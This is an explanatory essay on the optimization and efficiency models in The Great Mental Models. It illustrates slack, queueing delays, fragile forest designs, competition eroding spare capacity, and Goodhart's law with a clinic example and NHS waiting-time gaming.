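# Optimization in The Great Mental Models and the fragility of over-optimized systems

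## What do the authors say about optimization, and in which volume?

Optimization is one of the economics models in *The Great Mental Models*, a four-volume book series on general-purpose ideas for thinking and making decisions. It appears in Volume 4, *Economics and Art*, by Shane Parrish and Rhiannon Beaubien, which Penguin published in October 2024. The authors summarize optimizing as making the most of what you have, and they caution that this works only up to a point. They go further under Efficiency, a neighbouring model in the same volume, where they say that the more efficient a system becomes, the more easily a change in conditions can hurt it.

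### The series and its authors

Parrish founded Farnam Street, the website, newsletter and podcast business behind the books. Farnam Street's *Start Here* explains that the name comes from the Omaha street address of Berkshire Hathaway, the company of the investors Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger. Parrish got the idea of mental models from Munger. According to WRAL's *How an Intelligence Expert Helps Wall Street Mavens Think Smarter*, a syndicated New York Times profile, Parrish joined Canada's Communications Security Establishment just before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and was soon managing a large staff at 24. He wanted to make better decisions, so he read Munger and kept a blog about what he learned. At one point, 80 percent of its readers worked on Wall Street. According to the author note in Parrish and Beaubien's *The Great Mental Models, Volume 4* (2024), Beaubien also worked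 at a Canadian intelligence agency, for more than ten years, and leads the development of the series as Farnam Street's managing editor.

Volume 1 covers nine general thinking tools, Volume 2 covers physics, chemistry and biology, and Volume 3 covers systems and mathematics. Volume 4, on economics and art, is the last, according to Penguin Random House's *The Great Mental Models Series*. Parrish and Beaubien are named on every cover, and Rosie Leizrowice, a Farnam Street writer, co-wrote the third volume, according to 49th Shelf's *Rosie Leizrowice*.

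Farnam Street's *Mental Models* defines a mental model as "a simplified explanation of how something works". The web page summarizes about a hundred of them, each in one or a few paragraphs. Penguin Random House adds the condition that the model can be applied to other fields. A reader can then apply an economist's idea about budgets to a career or a hospital, but may forget the circumstances in which the idea was true.

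### The basic terms, with a clinic as the example

Farnam Street uses the word "optimization" loosely. The mathematical meaning is narrower and worth having first. Optimization is the search for the choice that scores best on a stated objective within given constraints. The objective is the quantity the optimizer tries to make as large or as small as possible, and a constraint is a limit that the choice has to respect. *Efficiency Is the Enemy*, a chapter of an online text hostile to the whole practice, gives the form that most textbooks use:

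$$\text{minimize } f_0(x) \quad \text{subject to } f_i(x) \le b_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, m$$

Here $x$ is the thing one can choose, $f_0$ is the objective, and each $f_i$ is a constraint with its limit $b_i$. (To maximize something, minimize its negative.)

Suppose a walk-in clinic with one doctor wants to treat as many patients as it can in the doctor's eight-hour day, or 480 minutes. The clinic's rules forbid visits shorter than ten minutes. Assume for now that someone is always waiting and that every visit lasts exactly $x$ minutes, so the clinic treats $480/x$ patients a day. The objective is the number of patients, and the constraints are the doctor's day and the ten-minute rule. The best choice is $x = 10$, which lets the clinic treat 48 people but leaves the doctor no spare time.

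Farnam Street's Trade-offs entry is the source of two related terms. A trade-off is giving up one thing to get another, and the opportunity cost is the thing given up. If the doctor spends twenty minutes with a worried patient instead of ten, the opportunity cost is one other patient the clinic turns away. Efficiency means getting a given result with the least waste of time, money or other resources, so a second clinic that treats the same 48 people with less paperwork is more efficient. A system is fragile if it tends to lose much of its performance when conditions change a little. A clinic would be fragile if one visit running fifteen minutes over could spoil the rest of the day.

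The formula also shows how much the clinic has to decide before it starts optimizing, since $480/x$ doesn't account for whether patients get better. *Efficiency Is the Enemy* complains more generally that optimization textbooks offer little guidance on how to turn a real problem into an objective and a list of constraints.

### The Optimization entry, claim by claim

The public excerpt of Volume 4 is the opening of its Scarcity chapter. Parrish and Beaubien begin with everyday cases such as one pizza for a hundred guests, Hermès handbags and the toilet paper that people hoarded early in the COVID pandemic. They then discuss the printing press at length, relying on Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* and quoting Christopher de Hamel on medieval book copying. They also quote Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir on how scarcity narrows attention. The Optimization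 chapter may follow the same pattern, with its own cases and sources, but no legitimate excerpt of it has turned up. An account of the Optimization model therefore has to rely on the authors' summary, which is only ten sentences long.

Farnam Street's entry on optimization starts from making the most of what you have. Resources are fixed, and the skill lies in what you get out of them. The entry later describes maximizing "our limited resources, whether time, money, or energy", which is a slip if taken literally. A clinic cannot maximize a doctor's time, because the doctor has a fixed 480 minutes. It can maximize what that time yields, but it has to specify what that is. The entry has no term for this objective, which makes its advice sound more complete than it is.

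Farnam Street then compares optimization to solving a puzzle, where a clever trick lets you skip steps and reach the answer sooner. Skipping steps differs from making the most of something because it concerns how you reach a result rather than how good the result is. In the clinic, if patients fill in a form while they wait, the doctor can skip the routine questions and lose nothing. If the doctor stops asking which other medicines a patient takes, that also saves a minute, and on most days nobody notices the difference. Farnam Street doesn't explain how to tell a wasteful step from one whose usefulness rarely shows.

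The entry then describes optimization as a tool that brings extraordinary results or "wasted effort and missed opportunities", depending on how well the user handles it. Those penalties are fairly mild. They fit someone who optimized the wrong thing, or optimized the right thing for too long, rather than a system that breaks.

Near the end, Farnam Street writes that optimization often works for you "until it doesn't". People are likely to remember this line, but it has almost no content as it stands because it includes no threshold or mechanism. It fits any outcome, since a success can be placed before the turning point and a failure after it. To be testable, it needs an account of what changes at that point.

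The next image, a student who writes the answer but doesn't show the work, may be meant to supply one. Farnam Street doesn't explain it, so both readings here are interpretations. On the first, nobody can check or reuse a bare answer. A student who found a trick for this problem can't solve it once the teacher changes a number, and if the answer is wrong, there is no work to show where the mistake was made. Similarly, a doctor could see more people by keeping no notes, until a patient comes back and a substitute has to start from nothing. This reading fits the preceding sentence, because the shortcut works until circumstances change. On the second reading, the student simply loses marks, because the teacher wanted the reasoning and the student went after the answer. The fault is then in the objective and was there from the start. The first reading suits the rest of the volume better, but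 ten sentences are too few to settle the question.

The last piece of advice is to know when to use optimization, when to let it go and when to avoid it. Again, there is no test for telling these cases apart. Farnam Street's *The Great Mental Models*, the page that advertises the books, comes a bit closer. In its one line on the model, Farnam Street promises to teach "when to maximize efficiency and when to prioritize adaptability", which at least makes clear that one might lose adaptability.

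### Where the fragility argument is

Most of the argument about fragility is in the Efficiency entry. Farnam Street defines efficiency there as getting the most done with the least waste, which is hard to distinguish from its definition of optimization. It also repeats the phrase about working until it doesn't, this time with a reason. Holding extra cash, stock or employees has an opportunity cost, and someone who looks only at efficiency may judge that cost too high and cut the extras. Doing so removes the margin of safety, which is the gap between what a system can handle and what it normally has to handle. When a supply shock or some other change arrives, the extras turn out to have been worth keeping. Farnam Street concludes that inefficiency in the short run is often efficient in the long run if it leaves you better able to adapt.

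Waste protects a system only if it could serve some purpose when something goes wrong. A doctor who spends twenty minutes a day looking for mislaid forms is inefficient and no safer for it. Farnam Street overstates the case when it says that a perfectly efficient system becomes more vulnerable to "any change". A shop with empty shelves is better off than a fully stocked one when the product goes out of fashion. The defensible claim is that efficiency exposes a system to the changes that its spare resources would have absorbed.

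Farnam Street also notes in the same entry that past a certain point further optimization yields little gain. This second limit, easily confused with the first, is the law of diminishing returns, a model from Volume 3. The clinic's first improvement might save the doctor an hour a day and its tenth might save half a minute. That is a reason to stop and do something else, but it doesn't show that the tenth improvement does harm. The claim that further optimization can do harm by making a system fragile needs separate evidence.

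The Scarcity entry also briefly discusses businesses that remove their "shock absorbers" and keep just enough resources for the day's output. Farnam Street expects the slightest hiccup to disrupt them. It adds a point missing from the Efficiency entry, that employees who sense that everything is in short supply begin to hoard. For example, a nurse who has run out of dressings twice will keep a private box, which makes the clinic's stock smaller and harder to find. The summary cites no study to support this, though it is plausible enough.

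Trade-offs gives the more general reason for all of this. If saying yes to one thing always means saying no to another, then the gain from optimizing comes with a loss somewhere, and the Optimization entry doesn't address who bears it. By this reasoning, the clinic reached its best result of 48 patients by accepting short visits and a day without a pause. The owner may still think that worthwhile.

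The word "fragile" appears in neither the Optimization nor the Efficiency entry. Farnam Street applies it to debt, which it compares to crossing a desert without a spare tire, and to the ecological niche, where a specialist does well as long as its surroundings don't change. In both cases, a close fit to present conditions makes change more damaging.

### A different warning from Volume 3

Global and Local Maxima, one of the mathematics models in Volume 3, is about the opposite mistake in optimization. A local maximum is better than every nearby choice, while the global maximum is the best of all. A walker in fog who climbs until every step leads down may be standing on a foothill. Farnam Street warns against settling for the first peak and points out that reaching a higher one can mean going down first.

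Suppose the clinic's owner has tried moving the furniture, changing the forms and reordering the queue, and every further adjustment makes things slightly worse. The clinic could still treat far more people if a trained nurse took the simple cases. But the doctor would lose hours to the training in the first month, and the daily count of patients would fall, so an owner who judges each change by the next day's count will never try it.

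The advice to keep searching conflicts in places with the advice to stop early. Farnam Street's Efficiency entry recommends the answer that "works well enough without too much fuss", which is roughly what the entry on maxima calls getting stuck. Both can be right because they address different failures. The owner who stops at a local maximum has a poor score on the objective and could have a better one. The owner of the clinic with no spare minute has an excellent score, but the problem is something the score leaves out or something that has not happened yet. These situations can look alike to the people in them, and the summaries do not help a reader tell which one they are in.

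The published Optimization entry doesn't mention artificial intelligence or Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The closest idea to Goodhart's law on the page is in the Incentives entry, where Farnam Street notes that badly designed rewards encourage short-term thinking and unethical behavior. Anyone who connects the Optimization model with Goodhart's law or artificial intelligence is extending it.

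Readers have extended the idea in other directions. Kyle Grieve devoted an episode of his investing podcast to Volume 4 in March 2026. Grieve's *How Economics and Art Shape Better Investors* (2026) opens by stating that optimization has led to catastrophic failures when the environment changes rapidly. According to its notes, the episode includes examples from business and biology. Catastrophic failure is a much stronger claim than the wasted effort described in the published Optimization entry, and Farnam Street attaches the condition about a changing environment to efficiency.

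## Why can removing spare capacity make a system fragile?

Simple mathematical models suggest two ways that removing spare cash, stock and staff can do harm. When a system runs close to full capacity, a small rise in demand can cause very long delays. And when a designer fits a system closely to past conditions, its protection may be in the wrong places once conditions change. Farnam Street's Efficiency entry doesn't explain how the harm happens or how large it is.

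### What slack is

Slack is spare capacity, such as time, stock, cash or staff, that normally sits idle and can absorb change. Farnam Street's 2021 essay *Efficiency Is the Enemy*, which is unrelated to the optimization text of the same name, retells an argument from the book *Slack*. In it, the management consultant DeMarco (2002) argues that more efficiency won't make companies faster or more agile.

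The essay describes an imaginary secretary, Gloria, who works for a chief executive, Tony, several decades ago. To a visitor, she seems to do nothing for much of the day. But when Tony needs a letter sent or an appointment moved, she does it within minutes because she has no other work in the way. If he filled her day with eight hours of typing, she would look more productive, but he would have to wait when he needed something done.

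DeMarco's own illustration is the puzzle with eight numbered tiles in a frame that has room for nine. If a ninth tile filled the frame, no tile could move. The empty square lets the player rearrange the whole layout, whereas Gloria's idle hours absorb requests that nobody could have scheduled. DeMarco mostly cares about rearrangement, and defines slack as "the degree of freedom required to effect change".

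Mathematicians use "slack" in a related sense. If a constraint has the form $f_i(x) \le b_i$, its slack is $b_i - f_i(x)$, the part of the limit that a choice leaves unused. The clinic with 48 ten-minute visits in a 480-minute day has zero slack. Optimization often leads to zero slack because using any spare minute could raise the score.

Farnam Street concedes that too much slack wastes resources and bores people, but says too little is a far more common problem. It gives no data for this claim and no method for working out the right amount, although such a method exists for waiting lines, at least.

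### How delay grows as a clinic fills up

The clinic's best result of 48 patients assumed that someone was always waiting and that every visit took the same time. Suppose instead that patients walk in at random and that visits vary in length, with an average of 15 minutes. There is still one doctor. Let $\lambda$ be the average number of patients who arrive per minute and $\mu = 1/15$ the number the doctor can treat per minute. MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue*, a set of lecture notes on the standard model of a single line with a single server, derives the average time a patient spends in the building, including the visit itself:

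$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda} = \frac{15}{1-u} \text{ minutes}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda}{\mu}$$

Here $u$ is the share of time the doctor is busy, which managers call utilization.

| Share of time the doctor is busy | Patients per eight-hour day | Average time in the clinic | Average time with 5% more patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 30 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 80% | about 26 | 75 minutes | 94 minutes |
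| 95% | about 30 | 300 minutes | 6,000 minutes (100 hours) |

Keeping the doctor busy 95 percent of the time instead of 80 percent lets the doctor treat about five more people a day, but it quadruples the average time patients spend in the clinic. It also makes the clinic far more fragile when demand rises slightly. At 80 percent, 5 percent more patients add about 19 minutes to the average time. At 95 percent, the same increase leaves the doctor busy 99.75 percent of the time, and the long-run average rises to 100 hours.

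This happens because the doctor can't save free time for later. Patients who arrive at random sometimes come in bunches, and a free quarter of an hour at ten o'clock can't be used to treat the crowd that comes in at eleven. The doctor needs free time after a bunch to catch up. A doctor who is busy 95 percent of the time has very little, so the next bunch usually arrives before the doctor has treated everyone in the last one.

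The formula assumes that arrivals are independent and come at a steady average rate, that visit lengths vary randomly according to an exponential distribution, that the waiting room has no limit, and that nobody gives up and leaves. It also gives a long-run average, whereas a real clinic starts empty each morning and closes in the evening. Nobody would wait 100 hours, because a clinic so close to its limit would run late on many days, send people home unseen, or lose them to other clinics. The exact figures at the high end are therefore unrealistic, but the steep rise in delay is real.

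The formula understates the problem in one respect, because real demand isn't steady. A teaching case from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a clinic where an average of 14.3 patients arrive per hour, but 20.7, or 45 percent more, arrive between eight and nine on a Monday morning. A doctor with 20 percent of the day free on average would have more work than time during such an hour.

A system needs more slack when its work is more variable. If patients came exactly every 15 minutes and each visit took exactly that long, the doctor could be busy all day and nobody would wait. Linda Green of Columbia University writes in *Queueing Theory and Modeling* that a clinic offering only eye tests will have shorter waits than an equally busy one that treats every kind of illness, because its visits vary less. A large hospital can also run at a higher utilization than a small one without longer delays. So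 a manager can sometimes make a system more efficient without making it more fragile, by making the work more regular or by merging two queues.

Managers don't always see the need for slack, though, because high utilization looks like productivity. US states have traditionally considered that more hospital beds might be needed only once average occupancy reached 85 percent. When Green wrote, occupancy at nonprofit hospitals was under 70 percent, and many people in health care concluded that there were too many beds. Largely for that reason, according to Green, the number of beds had fallen by almost 25 percent in twenty years. But average occupancy is a poor measure of how long patients wait for a bed when a hospital is busy.

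### Fitting a design to past conditions

A system can have plenty of slack and still be fragile if the slack is in the wrong place. In *Highly optimized tolerance*, the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle (1999) used the title phrase for systems that engineering or natural selection has tuned to perform well in a risky environment. They argued that such systems cope well with the disturbances their designers expected but are hypersensitive to unexpected ones and to design flaws.

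Carlson and Doyle's best-known example is a model forest on a grid, where each square holds a tree or stays empty. If a spark lands on a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid still holding trees after the fire. Planting at random works only up to a critical density, beyond which most trees join into one huge cluster that a single spark can burn. A forester who knows where sparks tend to land can plant more densely by leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks. Their shorter letter, *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, describes a procedure that fills a grid of 32 by 32 squares one tree at a time, always choosing the square that gives the best expected yield. The procedure reached yields above 0.9.

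The firebreaks are the forest's slack, since they grow no timber and matter only when there is a fire. The best design has many of them where sparks are common and few where sparks are rare. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a continuous version of the model. In a two-dimensional forest, the best area $s$ for a patch of trees depends on the local likelihood of a spark, $p$, as follows:

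$$s \propto p^{-2/3}$$

Where sparks are eight times rarer, the patches should be four times as large.

Suppose the dry half of a forest gets eight sparks for every one in the wet half. One forester uses firebreaks to divide the dry half into patches that are each 2.5 percent of the forest, and the wet half into patches that are each 10 percent. The average fire then burns about 3.3 percent of the forest. A second forester uses the same total length of firebreak to divide the whole forest into equal patches, so every fire burns about 4.4 percent. If the climate shifts and the two halves swap spark rates, the first forester's average loss rises to about 9.2 percent, roughly twice the second's, which stays at 4.4 percent.

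Carlson and Doyle found the same kind of reversal when they took a design optimized for one pattern of sparks and tested it with evenly spread sparks. Larger fires became more frequent than smaller ones, because the design had left large patches where nobody expected fires, and these were now the easiest to hit. A single tree planted by mistake in a firebreak can also let the fire through, whereas small changes to a randomly planted forest don't have this effect.

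Carlson and Doyle stress that the model isn't meant to be realistic and is "at best remotely connected with forest management". Newman and colleagues caution that the frequency of fires in real forests falls off much more slowly with size than it does in their solution. The model shows how a close fit to expected conditions can create a weakness, but foresters can't use it to estimate how large the weakness is.

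Software design involves a similar trade-off. Made of Bugs' *Efficiency trades off against resiliency*, a post by the software engineer Nelson Elhage, describes a code-checking tool called Sorbet. Its developers designed the whole tool around assumptions about how it would analyze code. This made Sorbet much faster but made some features that competing tools offer extremely hard to add. Elhage still thinks it was the right choice. Designing a system closely around its conditions is worthwhile if those conditions are stable enough.

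### Would a better objective include the slack?

An economist could fairly reply that none of this counts against optimization. If delays and large fires matter, they belong in the objective, and the best choice will then include slack.

The clinic shows how this works. Suppose the owner decides that one treated patient is worth 6.25 hours of patients' time, and subtracts the hours people spend in the building. A doctor who never stops treats four patients an hour, and the queueing model puts $u/(1-u)$ people in the clinic on average. The score per hour is therefore

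$$6.25 \times 4u - \frac{u}{1-u}$$

This is highest at $u = 0.8$, where it equals 16, and falls to 4.75 at $u = 0.95$. To maximize it, the owner now leaves the doctor free for a fifth of the day.

Newman and colleagues make the same argument about the forest. They replaced the yield with an objective that penalizes large losses more than proportionally, as a cautious investor would. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with stronger caution, and disastrous fires became far rarer. They warn that safety could reduce the yield more in other models. They also conjecture that the cautious design would hold up better if the sparks changed, because its largest patches are smaller.

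The objection is correct, and it narrows the claim about fragility. The owner who runs the clinic at 95 percent erred by choosing a poor measure of how well the clinic works, one that leaves out waiting, not by optimizing too much.

Correcting the objective is harder when nobody knows how likely the shocks are. The clinic's owner can learn from a year of records how irregularly patients arrive, but not when the next epidemic will come or how bad it will be. The forester had included fires in the objective and still lost heavily when the climate shifted. The optimization text *Efficiency Is the Enemy* makes this point when it describes optimizing as adapting to the past. It also quotes the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who think that optimization dominates decision-making only because people ignore "radical uncertainty", meaning uncertainty that nobody can assign reliable probabilities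 to.

Robust optimization, a branch of the field, tries to avoid using probabilities. The designer specifies a range of conditions the system might face, then picks the design whose worst result within that range is least bad. In the forest with two halves, that means equal patches, because no single spark can then burn more than 4.4 percent of the forest. While the old pattern lasts, each fire burns about an extra one percent of the forest under this design. But someone still has to choose the range, and a drought that lets fire jump across firebreaks may be outside it. This is a reason to hold some slack in a form that suits many purposes. Cash can pay for a temporary doctor or a new roof, and the owner doesn't need to predict which.

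### Why competition removes slack

Even an owner who knows how much slack the clinic needs may be unable to keep it. The blogger Scott Alexander explains why in *Studies On Slack*, a 2020 essay on Slate Star Codex, using a concept he credits to another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz.

Alexander imagines a planet where a solar flare once an eon kills every animal that has no magnetic shield. An animal with a shield needs 1 percent more energy. Between flares, the unshielded animals outcompete the others, until only a few new mutants have shields. If needing less energy meant 1 percent more offspring per generation, shielded animals would shrink from half the population to a hundredth in fewer than 500 generations. The next flare then kills nearly every animal. Universal shields would have saved the species, but no animal benefits from having one between flares. Similarly, a clinic that pays for a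 spare doctor has higher costs than its rival in every year without an epidemic, and may go out of business before an epidemic arrives.

Slack can also give a system room to change. In another of Alexander's examples, the animals on a planet have no eyes, and an eye needs three parts. Each part requires 1 percent more food, and none is useful without the others. Under intense competition, any animal with only the first part dies out. Where competition is weaker, its descendants may survive long enough to get the other two. Like the clinic that is training a nurse, an animal with one part of an eye has to do worse for a while before it can improve.

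Alexander still sees a need for some competition, because without it the animals that developed eyes would have no advantage and eyes wouldn't spread. His solution is a higher-level rule that protects slack below it, such as tenure, which lets a researcher spend years on a problem without publishing. Universities that compete for reputation have a reason to adopt tenure if it works.

These are thought experiments, and Alexander says the essay's historical examples are speculative. Slate Star Codex also notes that companies, unlike animals, can have investors who support them through years of losses in return for later profits. How much slack survives competition therefore depends partly on how patient the investors are.

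Slack may be hard to restore once it is gone. In *Optimal Illusions*, the applied mathematician Coco Krumme argues that it's easier to put an optimization in place than to undo it. One of her examples is the American bison. People killed tens of millions of bison within a couple of decades as they turned the West over to ranching and development, and she expects recovery to take hundreds of years. According to the announcement of her 2023 talk, *The False Promise of Optimization*, her work in scientific computing led her to see streamlined systems as less resilient. Krumme offers examples rather than measurements, and she says she doesn't think optimization is a bad thing.

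### Evidence from companies

The best-known study of how much slack a company should have, *Is slack good or bad for innovation?* (Nohria and Gulati, 1996), analyzed data from 264 departments of two multinational corporations and found that innovation was highest at intermediate levels of slack. A companion article, *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* (Nohria and Gulati, 1997), argues that departments with too little slack avoid any experiment that might fail, while those with too much become complacent and stop controlling which projects get funded.

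This supports DeMarco's view that an organization needs spare resources to change, as well as Farnam Street's concession that it can have too many. It is weaker evidence about fragility, because the study measured innovation and not how the departments coped with a shock. The survey also covered only two companies, and the pattern does not hold everywhere. *Organizational slack*, a study of 529 Taiwanese high-tech companies between 1997 and 2005, found the opposite pattern for performance, which was worst at middling levels of slack. The relationship also varied with the company's strategy and the kind of slack, so there is probably no single best amount that a manager could copy from another company.

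A manufacturer can protect itself against a failed delivery by keeping a stock of materials or by buying the same product from several countries. Lafrogne-Joussier (2025), in *Inventories, Diversification, and Trade Vulnerabilities*, studied both using tax and customs records for French manufacturers from 2012 to 2023. In 2019, importing manufacturers held an average of about 50 days' worth of materials. The smallest tenth of companies kept about 25 percent of their materials in stock and bought each imported product from about one country, while the largest tenth kept 15 percent and bought from about 4.5 countries. Companies that bought from more countries held less stock than others of the same size, and their imports fluctuated less.

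A company with low stocks or a single foreign source may therefore be less fragile than it looks. Lafrogne-Joussier counted 174 products that seemed at risk because French companies bought them from at most two countries on average and a few exporters dominated the world market. Only 79 remained after he excluded those whose importers held at least a month of stock.

These findings suggest that competition leaves companies some room to rebuild slack, but they are correlations, and the study doesn't measure how much production the stocks saved in a crisis. The average share of materials that these manufacturers kept in stock rose from 10 to 16 percent between 2018 and 2023. Lafrogne-Joussier thinks this may reflect growing uncertainty, although high inflation makes the figures for the last two years harder to interpret.

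## How does over-optimization differ from Goodhart's law?

Over-optimization happens when someone keeps raising the score on an objective after further gains have begun to reduce what they want. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes a worse guide once people aim at it. A poor measure is one cause of over-optimization. But a measure can become less reliable while results keep improving, and a system with an excellent measure can still fail because conditions change.

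Specialists don't always separate over-optimization from Goodhart's law. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant describe over-optimization as using a metric until further optimization is useless or harmful, and note that people sometimes call this Goodhart's law.

### What Goodhart wrote

In a 1975 remark about monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, a British economist at the Bank of England, wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose a central bank notices that prices have tended to rise faster after the money supply grew faster. It may try to control inflation by holding down the kinds of money it counts. Banks and their customers now have a reason to use kinds it doesn't count, and the old pattern stops holding.

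The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, it comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of British universities. Her wording is broader than Goodhart's and sounds like advice against having any targets. The blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* objects that Goodhart was making a technical point and, given his job, could hardly have opposed targets in general.

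Farnam Street's summaries don't mention Goodhart's law. Apart from the warning about badly designed rewards, the closest idea is in the entry on maps and territories, which describes a job candidate who has an outstanding résumé but can't do the work. The résumé is a poor proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what the employer wants. But the example doesn't suggest that résumés became less informative because employers relied on them.

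### A poor objective or a change in conditions

The clinic owner described earlier counted both treated patients and the hours people spent waiting, and so kept the doctor busy 80 percent of the time. If a flu outbreak brings in 25 percent more patients, the doctor has no free time left and the line keeps growing for as long as the outbreak lasts. The owner chose the right objective but may have forecast demand incorrectly.

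Now suppose there is no flu and someone is always waiting. The doctor gives each patient 15 minutes, treats 32 people a day and rarely sees anyone return with the same complaint. The number of visits is a fair guide to the number of people the clinic helps, so the owner starts paying the doctor per visit. The doctor cuts visits to ten minutes and fits in 48 a day, an increase of half, but four visits in ten fail and the patient has to come back. The clinic now successfully treats about 29 people a day, roughly a tenth fewer than before.

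If the outside world had not changed, the first clinic would have been fine, but the second would still be failing its patients. Something did change in the second clinic, as in Goodhart's example, but the owner caused it by putting pressure on the measure.

Both problems can occur together. The clinic with 48 short visits also has no slack, so it can't handle the extra patients in a flu outbreak. Failed visits already lead to about 19 return visits a day, which take up time the doctor could spend on new patients. The owner would get no warning from the visit count, which would be at its highest the day before the outbreak. Reserving a free hour each day would help with the flu, but as long as the owner pays per visit, the doctor has a reason to fill that hour with more visits.

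### Why a misleading score can still be useful

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional variant is the mildest, and they argue that it is unavoidable. Suppose the owner gives several doctors a trial week and hires the one with the highest score. The score depends partly on skill and partly on luck, such as which patients came in that week, so hiring the top scorer selects for both.

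Let $G$ be a doctor's true quality, $E$ the error due to luck, and $M$ the score:

$$M = G + E$$

Assume that $G$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. Because true quality and luck vary equally, a doctor who scores $m$ has an expected true quality of $m/2$.

| Number of candidates | Average top score | Average true quality of that candidate | Average quality of the truly best candidate |
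|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The winner's score overstates quality by an average of 1.09 with 10 candidates and 2.29 with 1,000. The larger pool makes the score more misleading but also gets the owner a much better doctor, so this is an example of Goodhart's law without over-optimization.

The owner can correct for the exaggeration. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, illustrates the regressional variant with a basketball team that picks players by height alone, and suggests Bayes' rule as the remedy. Here that means halving every score, which doesn't change who comes first. But the correction can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. If one doctor scores 3 after a single day, where luck has a standard deviation of 2, the expected quality is only 0.6. A doctor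 who scores 1.5 over a month, where luck has a standard deviation of 0.5, has an expected quality of 1.2 and is the better choice. No correction will let the owner reliably find the best candidate.

In this model, each extra point of score adds half a point of expected quality, however high the score already is, so harder selection can make the hire worse only if something breaks that link. One way to break it is for huge errors to be more common than huge differences in quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that quality can then fall as the top scores rise. The other three variants can also break the link.

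### When harder optimization does harm

In the extremal variant, optimization pushes a system into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose the clinic's records cover only visits of 12 to 20 minutes, and within that range the shorter visits went as well as the longer ones. The owner concludes that shorter is better and orders eight-minute visits. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this could go wrong. The harm from shortening visits may have been growing all along, but too slowly to notice within the recorded range. Or there may be a boundary, such as a length below which the doctor can't examine anyone and sends everybody to the hospital.

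The causal variant occurs when someone acts on a measure that was only a sign of what they wanted. On quiet days the clinic's waiting room is tidy and the doctor is unhurried, so a tidy room predicts good care. If the owner hires a cleaner, the room is tidy every day but the care stays the same. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even to someone who understands the system perfectly. A company may know exactly how wind behaves at a site and still spoil its estimates by building so many windmills that they slow the wind.

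In the adversarial variant, another person with different goals exploits the measure. A doctor paid per visit could ask a patient with two complaints to come back tomorrow for the second. The traditional example is a reward for dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant say the story may be a legend. They also connect this variant with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will corrupt it.

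Harder optimization can do harm even when nobody cheats. *Don't Over-Optimize Things*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a busy executive, Alice, who asks her assistant Bob to get her to a meeting in a nearby city as fast as possible. A taxi would take 90 minutes and the train about 100. Bob wants to do better, so he finds a helicopter that would take 65 minutes, then a driver willing to speed who could do it in 60. Sending the speeding driver to the helipad cuts the time to 57. He ends up considering clearing the street for a private jet and having Alice parachute onto the hotel roof.

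Bob's plans get worse the more thoroughly he searches. Alice never mentioned money, the law or her safety, because she expected him to choose between a taxi and a train. Those options came to mind first because they are common, and they are common because they are usually sensible. His first options therefore reflected knowledge that neither of them had put into words, and he lost it by searching further. The clinic's doctor risks the same loss when cutting a routine question whose purpose nobody wrote down.

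The post's first remedy is to think more about the purpose, perhaps by asking Alice what else matters to her. It suggests spending 3 to 30 percent of an activity's time on this, though the only calculation behind that range is a toy example. The second remedy is to optimize less hard, either by taking the first fairly good option or by collecting several and choosing the one that feels best. The post favors the first remedy but recommends some of both, since people rarely understand their purpose completely. Optimizing hard still makes sense when the purpose is clear, as in a chess final, or when some options may be hundreds of times better than others.

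One commenter suggested that this was the same as slack. A reply argued, apparently correctly, that slack is something a person or organization has, whereas Bob's problem is in how he judges a decision. An extra hour would not have helped him, because he would only have used it to find a stranger plan.

### Waiting-time targets in England

England's National Health Service is a large real example. From 2001, the government rated health care organizations from zero to three stars, mostly on their performance against targets. Managers of organizations that did badly could lose their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) examined the effects of this system, which they called "targets and terror".

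Reported performance improved sharply. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 percent of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some reached only 40 percent in 1999–2000, but after the target became a key part of the ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reached nearly 70 percent. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004.

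Some of this was an illusion. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of calls would fall gradually as response times got longer, but some services' records had a spike at eight minutes. The share of emergency calls that services classified as life-threatening also ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure they could see them within four hours of bringing them in. In the official figures for 2004–05, 96 percent of emergency patients got through within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said they had.

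The worst case was at a hospital that met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision because of this, and that is probably an undercount. Bevan and Hood also feared that gaming would spread as honest managers learned that honesty put them at a disadvantage. They compared this to Gresham's law, the idea that bad money drives out good, another of the economics models in Volume 4. They concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was real, partly because nobody systematically audited the data.

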